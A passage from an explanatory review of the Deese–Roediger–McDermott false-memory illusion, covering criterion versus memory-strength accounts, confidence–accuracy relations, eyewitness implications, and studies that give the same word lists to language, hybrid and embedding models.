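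Roediger and McDermott also note that some variables have opposite effects on true and false recognition, as delay did for Campoy and colleagues. If people applied a single criterion to every word, shifting it would change both in the same direction. This objection is weaker against Miller and Wolford's account, which allows different criteria for different types of word, but they would still need to explain why people become stricter about list words and more lenient about lures as time passes.

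A lenient criterion for answering "old" also doesn't easily explain the voices and other details that people report for lures, although some of those details are inferences. Gallo and colleagues (2004), in *Monitoring false recognition with criterial recollection*, cite theoretical and experimental objections to Miller and Wolford's version of the criterion explanation, but still call criterion shifts based on familiarity a critical concern for the whole field.

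More recent evidence suggests that people do sometimes reason from the theme. In the first of two experiments in *Strategic responding in false recognition tasks and the role of reasoning*, modelling of people's responses indicated that the experience of a true memory partly differs from that of accepting a related new word. In the second, people made more false alarms when they knew a list's otherwise unclear theme. Knowing the theme could make people more lenient, but knowing it while studying could also strengthen their memory of the list's gist.

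### What newer models add

Thomas Wickens and Elliot Hirshman fitted the strength model to real data in another commentary, published in 2000, replacing round numbers chosen for illustration with estimated parameters. Later models also include a proposed explanation of where the strength comes from.

*A global matching model of choice and response times* (Osth, Zhang and Williams, 2026) describes a mechanism by which the effects of presentation and association add together. Presentation adds a word's full match with the memory of itself, and association adds its partial matches with the memories of the other words. A weight, *w*, sets how much similarity of meaning counts compared with similarity of spelling. A person with a high *w* accepts "sleep" after words about sleep, while a person with a low *w* is more likely to accept a new word that shares most of its letters with the words on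 a list.

In one pair of experiments, Osth and colleagues tested each person on 60 lures from each kind of list. Across people, the model's predicted rates of accepting lures correlated between .85 and .94 with the actual rates, and the model also reproduced individuals' response times. Similarity between words can therefore account for much of false recognition, including differences between people. But the close fit doesn't rule out a lenient criterion, because a model in which the criterion varied might fit the same acceptance rates.

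The model by Parks and colleagues, which separates false recollection from familiarity, has a related limitation. It assumes that people apply the same criteria to lures and to unrelated new words. If people are more lenient towards lures, the model's estimates of familiarity will be too high. Its estimates of false recollection are safer because they depend on the strictest end of the confidence scale, where a modestly lower criterion would make little difference.

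### Choosing between two words

A *forced-choice test* reduces the role of the criterion. People see a studied word and a new word together, know that exactly one was on the list, and choose between them. They can compare the evidence that each word was studied without deciding how much evidence is enough.

The two accounts predict different results on this test. In Wixted and Stretch's example, a lure and a related studied word have the same average strength, so people should choose the lure half the time. Under the criterion account, a lure is no stronger than any other new word, so people should choose it as rarely as they choose an unrelated new word.

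Jou, Escamilla and colleagues (2018), in *The role of decision criterion in the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) false recognition memory*, found that false recognition fell greatly when people were forced to choose one word from each pair. It rose again to the hit rate for studied words when people saw the same pairs but could accept both words. They took this as a sign that the criterion matters. However, the strength account also predicts this rise, because people who are free to accept both words would call both "old" if both exceeded a fixed criterion.

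A fall from the usual old/new test isn't decisive either, since a lure that exactly matched a studied word would go from perhaps 75% to 50% just because people had to choose one. The useful comparison is with 50% and with the rate for unrelated words. Cooper and colleagues provide both in a second experiment, with 148 people:

| Measure | Neutral lists | Negative lists |
|---|---|---|
| Old/new test: studied words called "old" | 77% | 74% |
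| Old/new test: lures called "old" | 74% | 80% |
| Forced choice: lure chosen over a studied word | 28% | 49% |
| Forced choice: unrelated word chosen over a studied word | 13% | 12% |

On neutral lists, which most DRM experiments use, the result of 28% lies between the two predictions. If memory strength is normally distributed with equal spread for each type of word, the percentages put studied words 1.59 standard deviations above unrelated new words and 0.82 above lures, so a lure is about halfway between an unrelated new word and a studied one. The same calculation for the old/new test, where the false-alarm rate for unrelated words was 8%, puts the lure almost level with the studied words.

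By this estimate, real strength of evidence accounts for about half of what makes neutral lures seem like studied words, and leniency could account for up to half. The figure for leniency is probably too high, because someone who sees the studied word "table" beside the lure "chair" may recollect hearing "table" and choose it, even if "chair" would have been just as convincing alone. When people could accept both words, they called neutral studied words old 87% of the time beside a lure and 76% beside an unrelated word, so the words in a pair affect each other. Different people took each test, and the split could well differ with other lists.

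Cooper and colleagues report that people were more lenient towards negative words in some conditions, and interpret this as people changing their criterion from word to word. That conclusion relies on measured bias, which can't distinguish leniency from strength. In forced choice, people chose negative lures over studied words 49% of the time, so they could not tell the two apart. For those lists, strength alone can explain why people accept the lures as often as studied words.

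## When confidence tracks truth and when it does not

People may be sure they heard "sleep" because the evidence in memory is strong, because they need little evidence to feel sure, or both. Anyone deciding whether to believe them, however, needs to know how often people are right when they say they are sure.

The earliest experiment on confidence and accuracy that Tekin and Roediger (2017) could find for *The range of confidence scales* dates from 1913. Dallenbach showed people detailed pictures for a minute each and questioned them 5, 15 or 45 days later. The more certain people were of an answer, the more likely it was to be right. Hundreds of later experiments have found strong positive correlations between confidence and accuracy, no correlation, or negative ones. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers calculate the relationship and which items they put on the test.

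### Calibration and resolution

*Calibration* is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right at that level of confidence. *Resolution* is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A person can have good calibration and poor resolution, or the reverse.

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 20 questions and get 12 right. Anna rates her confidence at 60% every time. Her calibration is perfect because 60% of her answers are right, but her ratings don't help anyone pick out the eight wrong ones. Ben rates each of his right answers 95% and each of his wrong ones 85%. His resolution is perfect because anyone who trusted only the answers he rated 95% would never be misled. His calibration is poor because every answer he rated 85% was wrong.

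Correlations measure something closer to resolution, and researchers can calculate them in several ways:

- Across people: are people who are more confident on average also more accurate on average?
- Across items: are the words that people feel most confident about also the ones they most often get right?
- Within a person: is someone more confident in their own right answers than in their own wrong ones?

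Roediger, Wixted and DeSoto, in *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory*, review four methods and a hybrid for measuring how confidence relates to accuracy, and show that the choice of method affects the result. For example, if cautious people were just as accurate as bold ones, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across people would be weaker, even if everyone were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones.

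The usual measure within a person is the Goodman–Kruskal gamma. It takes every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer, and counts the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence (*C*) and those in which the wrong answer does (*D*). It ignores ties:

gamma = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

If someone gives three right answers confidence ratings of 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong answers ratings of 70 and 50, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in five of them, so gamma is (5 − 1)/6 = .67. Gamma is 1 when every right answer is rated above every wrong one, and negative when the person tended to be more confident in wrong answers.

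### Positive and negative correlations from the same test

Roediger and DeSoto (2014), in *Confidence and memory*, set out to produce positive, zero and negative correlations between confidence and accuracy with one procedure. They used category lists instead of DRM lists. Researchers compile norms for such lists by asking people to name as many members of a category, such as birds, as they can, and ranking the answers by how many people gave them. In the norms that Roediger and DeSoto used, "eagle" ranked first among birds.

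*Computerized methods for collecting confidence ratings* (DeSoto, 2015) describes two experiments with 96 students in all. The students studied 150 words and then judged 300, rating their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 100. The study lists left out the five most common members of each category, so a student might study many birds but not "eagle". These common members appeared on the test as lures, along with less common members of the same categories and words from other categories.

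A bird left off the study list differs from a critical lure because the other birds bring "eagle" to mind much less strongly than "bed" and "tired" bring "sleep", and because each list has several lures instead of one. The results therefore show what can happen when new words closely resemble studied ones, but the coefficients may not apply to DRM lists.

Confidence and accuracy were generally positively correlated for studied words, but negatively correlated for the five missing words under some methods of analysis. DeSoto's (2011) master's thesis, *Often Wrong but Never in Doubt*, reports correlations for a then unpublished experiment by Roediger and DeSoto with the same design. Across items, the correlation was .70 for the 150 studied words, −.54 for the 50 common lures, and .29 for all the words together. Students tended to feel more confident about the lures that fooled more of them.

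DeSoto and Roediger (2014), in *Positive and Negative Correlations Between Confidence and Accuracy for the Same Events*, found that confidence and accuracy were positively correlated for studied words on three measures. For unstudied words from the studied categories, the correlations were zero or negative.

The first experiment in DeSoto's thesis shows the same pattern in more detail. Forty-four students heard ten words from each of 12 categories. The test had 120 studied words, 120 lures from the same categories and 120 from others:

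| Type of word | Called "old" | Mean confidence when "old" | Mean confidence when "new" | Correlation across people | Gamma within a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied words | 73% | 83 | 51 | .68 | .73 |
| Related lures | 39% | 63 | 56 | .23 | −.21 |
| Unrelated lures | 10% | 53 | 63 | .55 | .16 |

The .23 and .16 did not differ significantly from zero. The −.21 did, so students tended to be more confident when they wrongly accepted a related lure than when they correctly rejected one.

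### Why the correlation turns negative

The negative gamma for lures depends on calculating gamma separately for studied words and lures. The right answer is always "old" for a studied word and always "new" for a lure. If people are generally more confident when they say "old" than when they say "new", gamma will be positive for studied words and negative for lures. A negative gamma for lures therefore doesn't by itself mean that people should be trusted less the surer they are.

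In DeSoto's experiment, students were more confident when they said "old" than when they said "new", for both studied words and related lures. For lures, this means they were more confident when they were wrong. But when the same answers are grouped by what the students said, confidence was higher for right answers in both groups. When they said "old", their average confidence was 83 for studied words and 63 for related lures. When they said "new", it was 56 for related lures, where they were right, and 51 for studied words, where they were wrong.

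The negative correlation is real, but it is a poor guide to whether to believe a confident "old". Someone listening to a witness doesn't already know which events happened, so they can sort answers only by what the witness said. When DeSoto calculated gamma for all the words on the test together, the average was .38 in both published experiments. This means that when a right and a wrong answer differed in confidence, students were more confident in the right one about 69% of the time.

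Masset and Kepecs, in *Resolving the reversal paradox of memory confidence*, reach a similar conclusion by reanalyzing Roediger and DeSoto's data. They liken the reversal to Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship changes direction when the data are split into groups. They measure a word's difficulty by the share of people who judged it correctly. When students said "old", their confidence rose with this share for studied words (*r* = .37) and fell with it for lures (*r* = −.36). People who honestly reported their chance of being right, given the evidence they had, would produce the same pattern. A lure that seems a lot like a studied word should fool many people and make them confident.

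The reanalysis also shows that different people tended to make the same mistakes. The share of students who judged each common lure correctly in the first experiment correlated .72 with the share among different students in the second. The correlation was .68 for less common members of the categories and a nonsignificant .15 for unrelated words. If one person confidently remembers a word that was never on the list, others who heard the same list may well remember it too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

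### How many of the recalled words are right

Measuring *output-bound accuracy*, the share of reported words that were on the list, gives a very different picture. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011), in *An Output-Bound Perspective on False Memories*, contrast this accuracy with the usual measure, the share of studied words that a person recalls. Someone who hears 50 words and writes down 40, of which 36 are right, has recalled 72% of the words with an accuracy of 90%.

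For a DRM list, the calculation needs the number of words on the list (*n*), the share of them that people recall (*p*), how often they recall the lure (*c*) and the average number of other wrong words per list (*e*):

output-bound accuracy = *np* / (*np* + *c* + *e*)

In the second 1995 experiment, students recalled 62% of the 15 studied words, or 9.3 words per list. They also wrote down the lure for 55% of the lists, which adds an average of 0.55 wrong words per list. If we ignore any other wrong words, 94% of the words they wrote down were still correct (9.3 / 9.85).

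In the first experiment, students recalled on average 65% of the 12 words on each list, or 7.8 words, along with 0.40 lures and about 0.14 other wrong words. So 7.8 of the 8.34 words they recalled per list were correct, which is again 94%.

Koriat and colleagues calculated the percentage of recalled words that were correct in 108 published studies or experimental conditions. The average was 89% and the median was 92%. In the 69 cases that used standard conditions, where young adults tried to learn each list and recalled it immediately afterward, the average was above 93%. Across all the studies, people recalled about half of the studied words and about a third of the lures. Lures made up 6% of the words they wrote down, and other wrong words made up 5%.

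Even people who have read about the DRM illusion seem surprised that a recalled word is more likely to be a studied word than a lure. Koriat and colleagues questioned 38 psychology students who had read and discussed a chapter on the illusion in a seminar on memory distortions. They asked whether a recalled word is more likely to be a lure, more likely to be a studied word, or about equally likely to be either. Only 8% correctly chose the studied word, and 84% thought the chances were about equal. The students had probably confused the chance that someone recalls the lure with the chance that a recalled word is the lure.

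How often people recall lures says surprisingly little about how accurate their recall is overall. Across the studies, the correlation between the two was −.02. Some conditions that leave people with little memory for the list also leave them with little reason to think of the lure. In a 2002 experiment by Seamon and colleagues, one of the 108 cases shows this clearly when set beside two others from the same experiment:

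| When people recalled the words | Studied words recalled | Lures recalled | Recalled words that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 17% | 28% | 80% |
| After two weeks | 7% | 27% | 65% |
| After two months | 4% | 12% | 38% |

People recalled the fewest lures after two months, but by then most of what they wrote down was wrong. The 89% average comes mostly from people who recalled the words immediately (105 of the 108 cases had no long delay), so it can't be assumed to hold for old memories.

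In free recall, people can also leave out words they doubt. In earlier experiments by Koriat and Goldsmith, the average gamma correlation between people's confidence in an answer and their choice to report it was often above .95. Giving people this choice raised their accuracy considerably. This option helps much less with critical lures, because people are often confident in them.

One objection is that the lists guarantee a high score, because each has fifteen words supporting one lure, so even someone who always recalled the lure would get most of their answers right. Koriat and colleagues reply that this is part of the finding, since it takes many related words to produce one error. That seems a fair reply about word lists, though it leaves open how often events outside the laboratory suggest something that didn't happen. Koriat and colleagues also accept that counting errors treats them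 all as equally serious. A witness who described a robbery accurately except for adding a gun would be counted as making only one error.

### The mix of words on the test

The high accuracy of recall and the high confidence in lures are compatible, because the share of confident answers that are right depends heavily on how many lures people have a chance to accept. If a recognition test has *S* studied words and *L* critical lures, and people are sure they heard a share *h* of the studied words and a share *f* of the lures, then:

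share of "sure old" answers that are right = *Sh* / (*Sh* + *Lf*)

In the first 1995 experiment, students were sure of 75% of the studied words and 58% of the lures. Keeping those two rates fixed and changing only the test gives these results:

| Words on the test | "Sure old" answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Studied words, no critical lures | nearly 100% |
| 15 studied words for each lure | 95% |
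| 12 studied words and 6 lures, as in 1995 | 72% |
| Equal numbers | 56% |
| Twice as many lures as studied words | 39% |

The test in the first row can include any number of weakly related and unrelated words with little effect on the result, because students were almost never sure they had heard those. The test in the second row has the same proportions as a complete DRM list with its lure, and its result is close to the 94% accuracy of recall. With the same memories and the same way of using the scale, the same students could be right almost every time they were sure on one test and only slightly more than half the time on another.

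The calculation assumes that people would rate a word the same way whatever else was on the test, which is probably not quite true. When DeSoto left the unrelated lures out of a category test in a second experiment, students made fewer false alarms. Still, people would have to change their ratings a great deal to cancel out the effect of the mix of words.

Dividing *h* by *f* shows how much a "sure old" answer helps to tell a studied word from a lure. In 1995, students were only 1.3 times (.75/.58) as likely to answer "sure old" to a studied word as to a lure. For Norman and Schacter's students the ratio was 2, which would make 67% of their "sure old" answers right on a test with equal numbers of studied words and lures. For their older adults it was about 1.1, which would make 52% right, so their confidence barely distinguished words they had heard from words the list had merely suggested.

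The 1995 ratings also show the difference between calibration and resolution. On the students' test, only about 23% of their "probably old" answers were right, compared with 72% of their "sure old" answers. Their confidence therefore had fairly good resolution, meaning that it separated right answers from wrong ones, even with six lures on the test. But it was poorly calibrated, because more than a quarter of their "sure old" answers were wrong.

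The strength of the lures matters as well as their number. Tekin and Roediger had people study 100 words before each test, which contained equal numbers of studied words and lures. Each lure was a close associate of one studied word, such as "chair" for "table". In the top quarter of the confidence scale, 83% of "old" answers were right, and in the top fifth, 88% were. In the lowest confidence groups, fewer than half were right.

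Students in DeSoto's study, who heard ten members of each category, were right about 80% of the time at the highest confidence when tested against related lures. With an equal mix of studied words and critical lures, the figure is 56%. These experiments used different scales and materials, but the order makes sense because only one studied word suggests "chair" on Tekin and Roediger's test, whereas a dozen suggest the critical lure on a DRM test.

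Confidence may also track accuracy better when people recollect something. In *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition*, people chose between pictures they had seen and new ones. When the new picture looked similar, they were right 80% of the time at the highest confidence and 61% to 68% of the time below it. But when they chose without remembering anything about the picture, higher confidence did not go with higher accuracy. Asking whether people remember something helps less with DRM lists, because they often claim to remember the lures too.

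### Why people are most confident in the common answer

Critical lures are unusual because most people get them wrong. In 1995, students got 84% of them wrong. Asher Koriat has studied the same situation with general-knowledge questions. Most people know the answer to some of these questions and share a mistaken belief about others.

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found that confidence was positively correlated with accuracy for questions that most people answered correctly, and negatively correlated for questions that most people answered wrongly. In both cases, people who gave the popular answer were more confident than those who didn't, a pattern Koriat calls the *consensuality principle*. For example, if most people in a group believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the minority who correctly answer "Canberra" will tend to be less confident.

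This can happen even when people don't know what others think. Koriat's results suggest that people rely on how quickly and consistently they arrive at an answer, and they tend to reach popular answers faster and more consistently. To see how consistency could have this effect, suppose each person thinks of three considerations, each with a 70% chance of favouring the wrong answer. They choose the answer that most of the three favour and feel sure only if all three agree. About 78% of people will then answer wrongly, and 44% of those people will feel sure. Of the 22% who answer correctly, only 12.5% will feel sure.

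The 1995 recognition ratings follow the same pattern:

| Type of word | Majority answer | Sure, when giving the majority answer | Sure, when giving the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied words | "Old" (right) | 87% | 36% |
| Critical lures | "Old" (wrong) | 69% | 50% |
| Weakly related words | "New" (right) | 56% | close to 0% |
| Unrelated words | "New" (right) | 82% | close to 0% |

For every type of word, students were more often sure when they agreed with the majority. The majority was wrong only about the critical lures, and for those words, students who answered correctly were less often sure than students who answered incorrectly. The 50% figure is rough because it rests on only about 35 answers. The shared-strength model from the debate about criteria predicts much the same pattern, because in that model a word strong enough to persuade most people is also strong enough to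 make many of them sure.

Koriat (2018) tested the principle in 16 experiments, using questions that each offered two answers. People were more confident in their right answers than their wrong ones on questions that most people got right, and more confident in their wrong answers on questions that most people got wrong. When Koriat chose questions to cover the whole range of difficulty, average confidence followed a U shape, high when nearly everyone was right or nearly everyone was wrong and lower when people were evenly divided.

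Koriat concludes that the usual positive correlation between confidence and accuracy depends heavily on which questions researchers choose. A representative set contains many questions that most people answer correctly, because people's beliefs are mostly adapted to the world they live in. On such a set, a person who is confident because an answer comes quickly and consistently will usually be right. A test full of critical lures is highly unrepresentative.

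In *Collective memory for American leaders*, which tested memory for presidents rather than word lists, people saw names and faces and judged whether each person had been president. The more often people called someone a president, the more confident they were in that answer, with a correlation of .58. An earlier study by Roediger and DeSoto found a correlation of .95. More people identified Hubert Humphrey, a vice president who lost the 1968 election, as a president (56%) than Warren Harding, who was one (30%).

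### Deceptive sentences and pictures

William Brewer and Cristina Sampaio attribute misplaced confidence to people's beliefs about how memory works. In two sentence-recall experiments, Brewer, Sampaio and Barlow (2005) mixed ordinary sentences with deceptive ones. Some deceptive sentences contained a word that people easily replace with a synonym, as when someone reads "couch" and recalls "sofa". Others made it easy to infer something they did not state.

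Confidence was strongly related to accuracy for the ordinary sentences, but much less so for the deceptive ones. Brewer and colleagues propose that people judge a memory partly by whether they can recall the whole sentence, believing that complete memories are accurate. This rule is sensible for ordinary sentences because people who have forgotten a word usually notice a gap. In a deceptive sentence, a synonym fills the gap, so they don't notice it. Tekin and Roediger cite recognition experiments by Sampaio and Brewer among those in which the correlation between confidence and accuracy became negative.

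Related material can even raise confidence while reducing accuracy. *Studying related pictures can reduce accuracy, but increase confidence* (Chandler, 1994) reports 14 experiments in which people studied nature pictures, such as one of a lake, and later chose between that picture and a new one of a different lake. When they had also studied a third lake picture, they often chose less accurately but felt more confident. The third picture presumably made lakes in general more familiar without helping people tell these two apart.

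Telling people which answers were wrong seems to help more than giving them a general warning. In a third experiment, DeSoto gave students feedback on their answers and then let them study the category lists again. On a final test, the students made few high-confidence false alarms to the common words missing from the lists. Such feedback is possible only when someone knows the correct answers.

### Confident witnesses

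These results matter most in court, where a single confident identification can convict someone. DNA evidence has exonerated many people whom eyewitnesses had wrongly identified, and some courts now advise juries to disregard a witness's confidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that this advice goes too far, because a witness's confidence is usually a highly reliable sign of accuracy when police use appropriate identification procedures.

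The word-list calculations suggest one reason the procedure matters so much. In a fair lineup, the other people fit the witness's description about as well as the suspect does, so an innocent suspect does not stand out. But if police find a suspect by looking for someone who closely resembles the culprit, an innocent suspect is much like "sleep" on a recognition test. The witness may find the face very familiar and be sincerely confident, and other witnesses to the same crime may make the same mistake.

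## What language models do when given the same lists

Researchers have also given DRM lists to language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They put the lists in the model's input and then ask it whether words like "sleep" and "blanket" were on them.

The test resembles the human one, except that people hear the words once and then have to rely on memory. The lists normally stay in a model's input while it answers, as in an open-book exam. Most current models use a mechanism called *attention*, which keeps a separate record of each earlier piece of text and lets the model draw on any of them. A model can therefore check whether "sleep" is on the list, as well as respond to how well it fits.

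### Tests with the list still in the input

In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) studied memory and executive functioning (the control of attention and behaviour). They put 18 lists into the first message of a conversation. Each later message contained one word, and the model had to answer "Z" if the word was on a list and "M" if it was not. The test included the 18 critical lures, seven studied words from each list, and control words from other DRM lists. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, so they ran the test with 30 versions of the instructions and layout. They did not ask the models to reason in writing before answering.

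The sizes in the table are in billions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training:

| Model | Critical lures called "old" | Control words called "old" | Studied words called "old" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 7% | 0% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 32% | 33% | 98% |
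| Qwen2, 72 billion | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The larger model in each family almost never accepted a lure, whereas people, by the paper's main estimate, accept about 70% of the lures from these lists. Only the smaller Gemma model showed a sizeable DRM effect. The smaller Qwen model accepted more lures, but it accepted just as many control words, so it was answering "Z" too often. Accuracy did not fall as the conversation went on.

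Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, followed the second 1995 experiment more closely. They gave GPT-4.1 eight lists of 15 words, then a 48-word test that included the eight critical lures. The model labeled every studied word old, as well as 11.4% of the critical lures and 5.3% of the other new words.

Cao and colleagues describe this as consistent with the human illusion. The effect is in the same direction but tiny. With eight lures on the test, the gap between 11.4% and 5.3% is about half a word, which could easily be chance unless they ran the test many times. Two much smaller models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected every lure, though each was tested only once.

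GPT-4.1 still recognised every studied word when it had to solve arithmetic problems before the test. Such a task takes up people's time and attention while the memory fades, but for the model it only adds text after the list. Delays can matter in other set-ups. *Memory GAPS* (2024) describes a recognition test adapted from Tulving, without DRM lists, in which Mistral 7B made no false alarms when tested immediately but made more than people did after a delay.

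These results suggest that the illusion largely disappears when the words are still available, but the broadest test so far complicates that conclusion. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a text version of a DRM experiment to 54 publicly downloadable models and compared the results with human data. Without a warning, the models accepted 45% of the lures and people accepted 77%. Warnings lowered both figures by about five percentage points.

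The average for the models is misleading, because many of them could barely do the task. Only 21 of the 54 accepted studied words reliably more often than new ones. The results for those 21 look much more human:

| Group | Acceptance of lures minus acceptance of unrelated new words |
|---|---|
| People | 46 points |
| All 54 models | 16 points |
| The 21 models that passed the basic check | 40 points |
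| The other 33 models | about 1 point |
| The 9 models with at least 27 billion parameters | 35 points |

The figure for the 33 models follows from the two averages above it, so nearly all of the effect came from models that could tell old words from new. The 40-point estimate is imprecise (95% interval about 28 to 57), but even the lower end is far above the results for the large models in the 2025 study.

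It is not clear why the two studies disagree. They used different lists, instructions and models, and Hou and colleagues took a single answer to each question, while de Langis and colleagues averaged over 30 versions of the prompt. Running both procedures on the same models would help explain the difference. Models evidently don't always use the exact words in their input. In another of Hou and colleagues' memory tests, a written list stayed visible throughout, and the models still wrongly accepted 28% of new words, compared with 4% for people.

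None of these experiments included the leading closed models of late 2026. GPT-4.1 is the only closed model among those tested.

### Separating the words from their gist

A more revealing experiment removes the exact words and leaves a summary. Hybrid models make this possible because they combine attention, which adds new records as the text gets longer, with a *recurrent state*, which is a fixed-size set of numbers. The model updates these numbers as it reads, fitting everything into the same space.

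Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, had hybrid models read a list, then erased either the attention records or the recurrent state before asking about a word. For instance, after a list containing "bed", "rest" and "pillow", they asked whether the word "sleep" had been in it. They also used lists unrelated to the test word and lists that included it, the latter allowing the same kind of comparison as Miller and Wolford's experiment with people.

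The table shows how often each model answered "yes":

| Model | Recurrent state only: lure | Recurrent state only: same word, when in the list | Recurrent state only: unrelated word | Attention only: lure | Attention only: unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 87% | 98% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 89% | 93% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 29% | 48% | 1% | 29% | 20% |
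| Falcon-H1, 3 billion | 45% | 72% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1, 7 billion | 99% | 99% | 18% | 60% | 56% |
| Falcon-H1, 34 billion | 72% | 100% | 0% | 32% | 11% |

None of the models accepted any lures when both the recurrent state and attention were intact. With only the recurrent state, the two smaller Qwen models accepted nearly nine in ten lures but usually rejected unrelated words. With only attention, they rejected almost all lures and unrelated words.

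The other models' results are less clear-cut. With attention alone, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model answered "yes" to more than half of the lures, but it did so almost as often for unrelated words. Its "yes" rate was 4 percentage points higher for lures than for unrelated words with attention alone, and 81 points higher with the recurrent state alone. The corresponding differences were 9 and 28 points for the largest Qwen model, and 21 and 72 for the largest Falcon model. In all six models, the list's theme caused more errors when only the recurrent state remained than when only attention did.

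In another experiment, the models read a small dictionary of made-up entries and had to give the value stored under one of them. They never succeeded with only the recurrent state, but succeeded 64% to 99% of the time with only attention. The recurrent state seems to preserve what a list was about, but not its entries in a form the model can look up. The recurrent state resembles the gist traces of fuzzy-trace theory, and the attention records resemble verbatim traces.

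The recurrent state also carries information about parts of words. After reading "sunflower" and "moonlight", models with only the recurrent state sometimes accepted "sunlight". The 4-billion Qwen model accepted 32% of such combinations, compared with 18% when only the first part had appeared and 5% when only the second had.

Erasing half of a model's memory puts it in a state that never arises in normal use. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch, rather than the contents of the remaining half, could cause some of the errors. Most models seldom accept unrelated words, so general confusion is unlikely to explain the lure errors, but the exact percentages may be a poor guide to how the recurrent state works in an intact model.

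### Similarity between stored word vectors

Two further papers test stored meanings with *embedding models* instead of questioning a language model. An embedding model turns text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Search systems compare these vectors to find relevant documents. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

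Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, used the embedding model BGE-large to convert the 24 lists from 1995 and their lures into vectors. They counted a word as "recognised" if its similarity to the list exceeded a threshold. With the threshold at 0.82, the system accepted 14 of the 24 critical lures (.583) and no unrelated words. They compared this with a human rate of about .55.

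The researchers chose the threshold by trying values from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 and taking one at which the system accepted no unrelated words. They did not adjust it to match the human figure, and they describe it as a convention with no special theoretical meaning. But the result still depends on the threshold. If a single unrelated word happened to resemble a list, the threshold would have to be higher, and the system would accept fewer lures.

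The close match with people also depends on which human figure is used. The 55% from the second 1995 experiment is a rate of false *recall*, but deciding whether a word exceeds a threshold is more like recognition. On the recognition test, the same students accepted at least 72% of the lures. They also accepted some words from unheard lists, so they used a more lenient criterion than the vector system. Ray Barman and colleagues add that BGE-large is designed for sentences and other embedding models might give different rates for single words.

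In a second paper, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, compared several ways of storing and finding information:

| System | Critical lures accepted |
|---|---|
| BGE-large vectors | .583 |
| Network of linked vectors from a smaller embedding model | .208 |
| Keyword search | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with the list in its input | 0 |

The BGE-large result is the same as before, although this paper gives the threshold as 0.864. The drop to .208 with a different embedding model and search method suggests that the near match with .55 is partly luck. A more robust finding is that lures were more similar to their lists than unrelated words were, over a wide range of thresholds.

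*The Price of Meaning* also offers a mathematical reason why adjusting the threshold can't always fix the problem. Suppose the system accepts every studied word with a score at least *m* above the threshold τ. If the lure's vector were exactly a weighted average of the studied words' vectors, its score would be the same weighted average of their scores, and so also at least τ + *m*. If it differs from such an average by a small amount that changes the score by at most δ, then:

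score of the lure ≥ τ + *m* − δ

The system must therefore accept the lure whenever δ is smaller than *m*. The argument is sound, and it explains why a word at the centre of a list's meaning is hard to exclude. Ray Barman and colleagues report that the condition held for all 24 lures, but that the system rejected ten of them at their chosen threshold. For those ten lists, the system must have rejected some studied words too, or accepted them by too small a margin for the result to apply.

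Keyword search avoids the error because it matches words rather than meanings. However, it can't find a relevant passage that uses different words, and its results agreed with those of the vector search for only 15.5% of queries. The language model can respond to meaning, but it avoids the error because it can also check the literal sequence of words. Ray Barman and colleagues point out that people have no such record outside their own memory.

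This contrast and the hybrid models suggest that a system makes the error when it keeps only the meaning of a list, and avoids it when it checks the exact words. The models in Hou and colleagues' study show that having the words available isn't enough. The contrast also fits fuzzy-trace theory's account of the human error, although it can't show that human memory uses anything like these vectors.

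### Confidence and source

A similarity of 0.9 is a measurement that researchers make on two vectors, and they also decide which values count as "old". In signal detection terms, the similarity is closer to strength of evidence than to a report of confidence, and the threshold is the criterion. The vector experiments therefore show how a lure could be as strong as a studied word, as global matching models propose, but they don't explain why anyone would be sure the lure was on the list or remember a voice saying it.

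None of the studies above reports how confident a model was in a critical lure, or whether it claimed to remember one. Hou and colleagues collected confidence ratings on other tasks, and de Langis and colleagues reported the probabilities models assigned to their answers only for tasks without DRM lists.

Cao and colleagues did measure strength of evidence, using made-up pairs of objects and locations instead of DRM lists. GPT-4.1 read 980 pairs and then judged them along with 980 new combinations of the same objects and locations. For each one, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers:

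evidence = log [P("old") / P("new")]

The model recognised at least 97% of the studied pairs whether each object had appeared with one location or with twenty. Its false alarms to new combinations rose from 17% with one location to 53% with twenty, and the average evidence for these combinations rose from −4.7 to about 0, or even odds. Studied pairs averaged 8.3 in the twenty-location condition, or odds of about 4,000 to 1 in favour of "old", so the probabilities still separated true pairs from false ones on average. But the evidence for false pairs varied widely. If it was spread evenly around zero, about a quarter of them had odds of at least 80 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, even though the correct pairs were in the input.

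*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) is the closest study to a source attribution test. The researchers gave six Gemma and Llama models pairs of related words from 36 DRM lists. The model had to either copy the second word of a pair or supply its own. It then had to identify whether the word had come from the user or from itself, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

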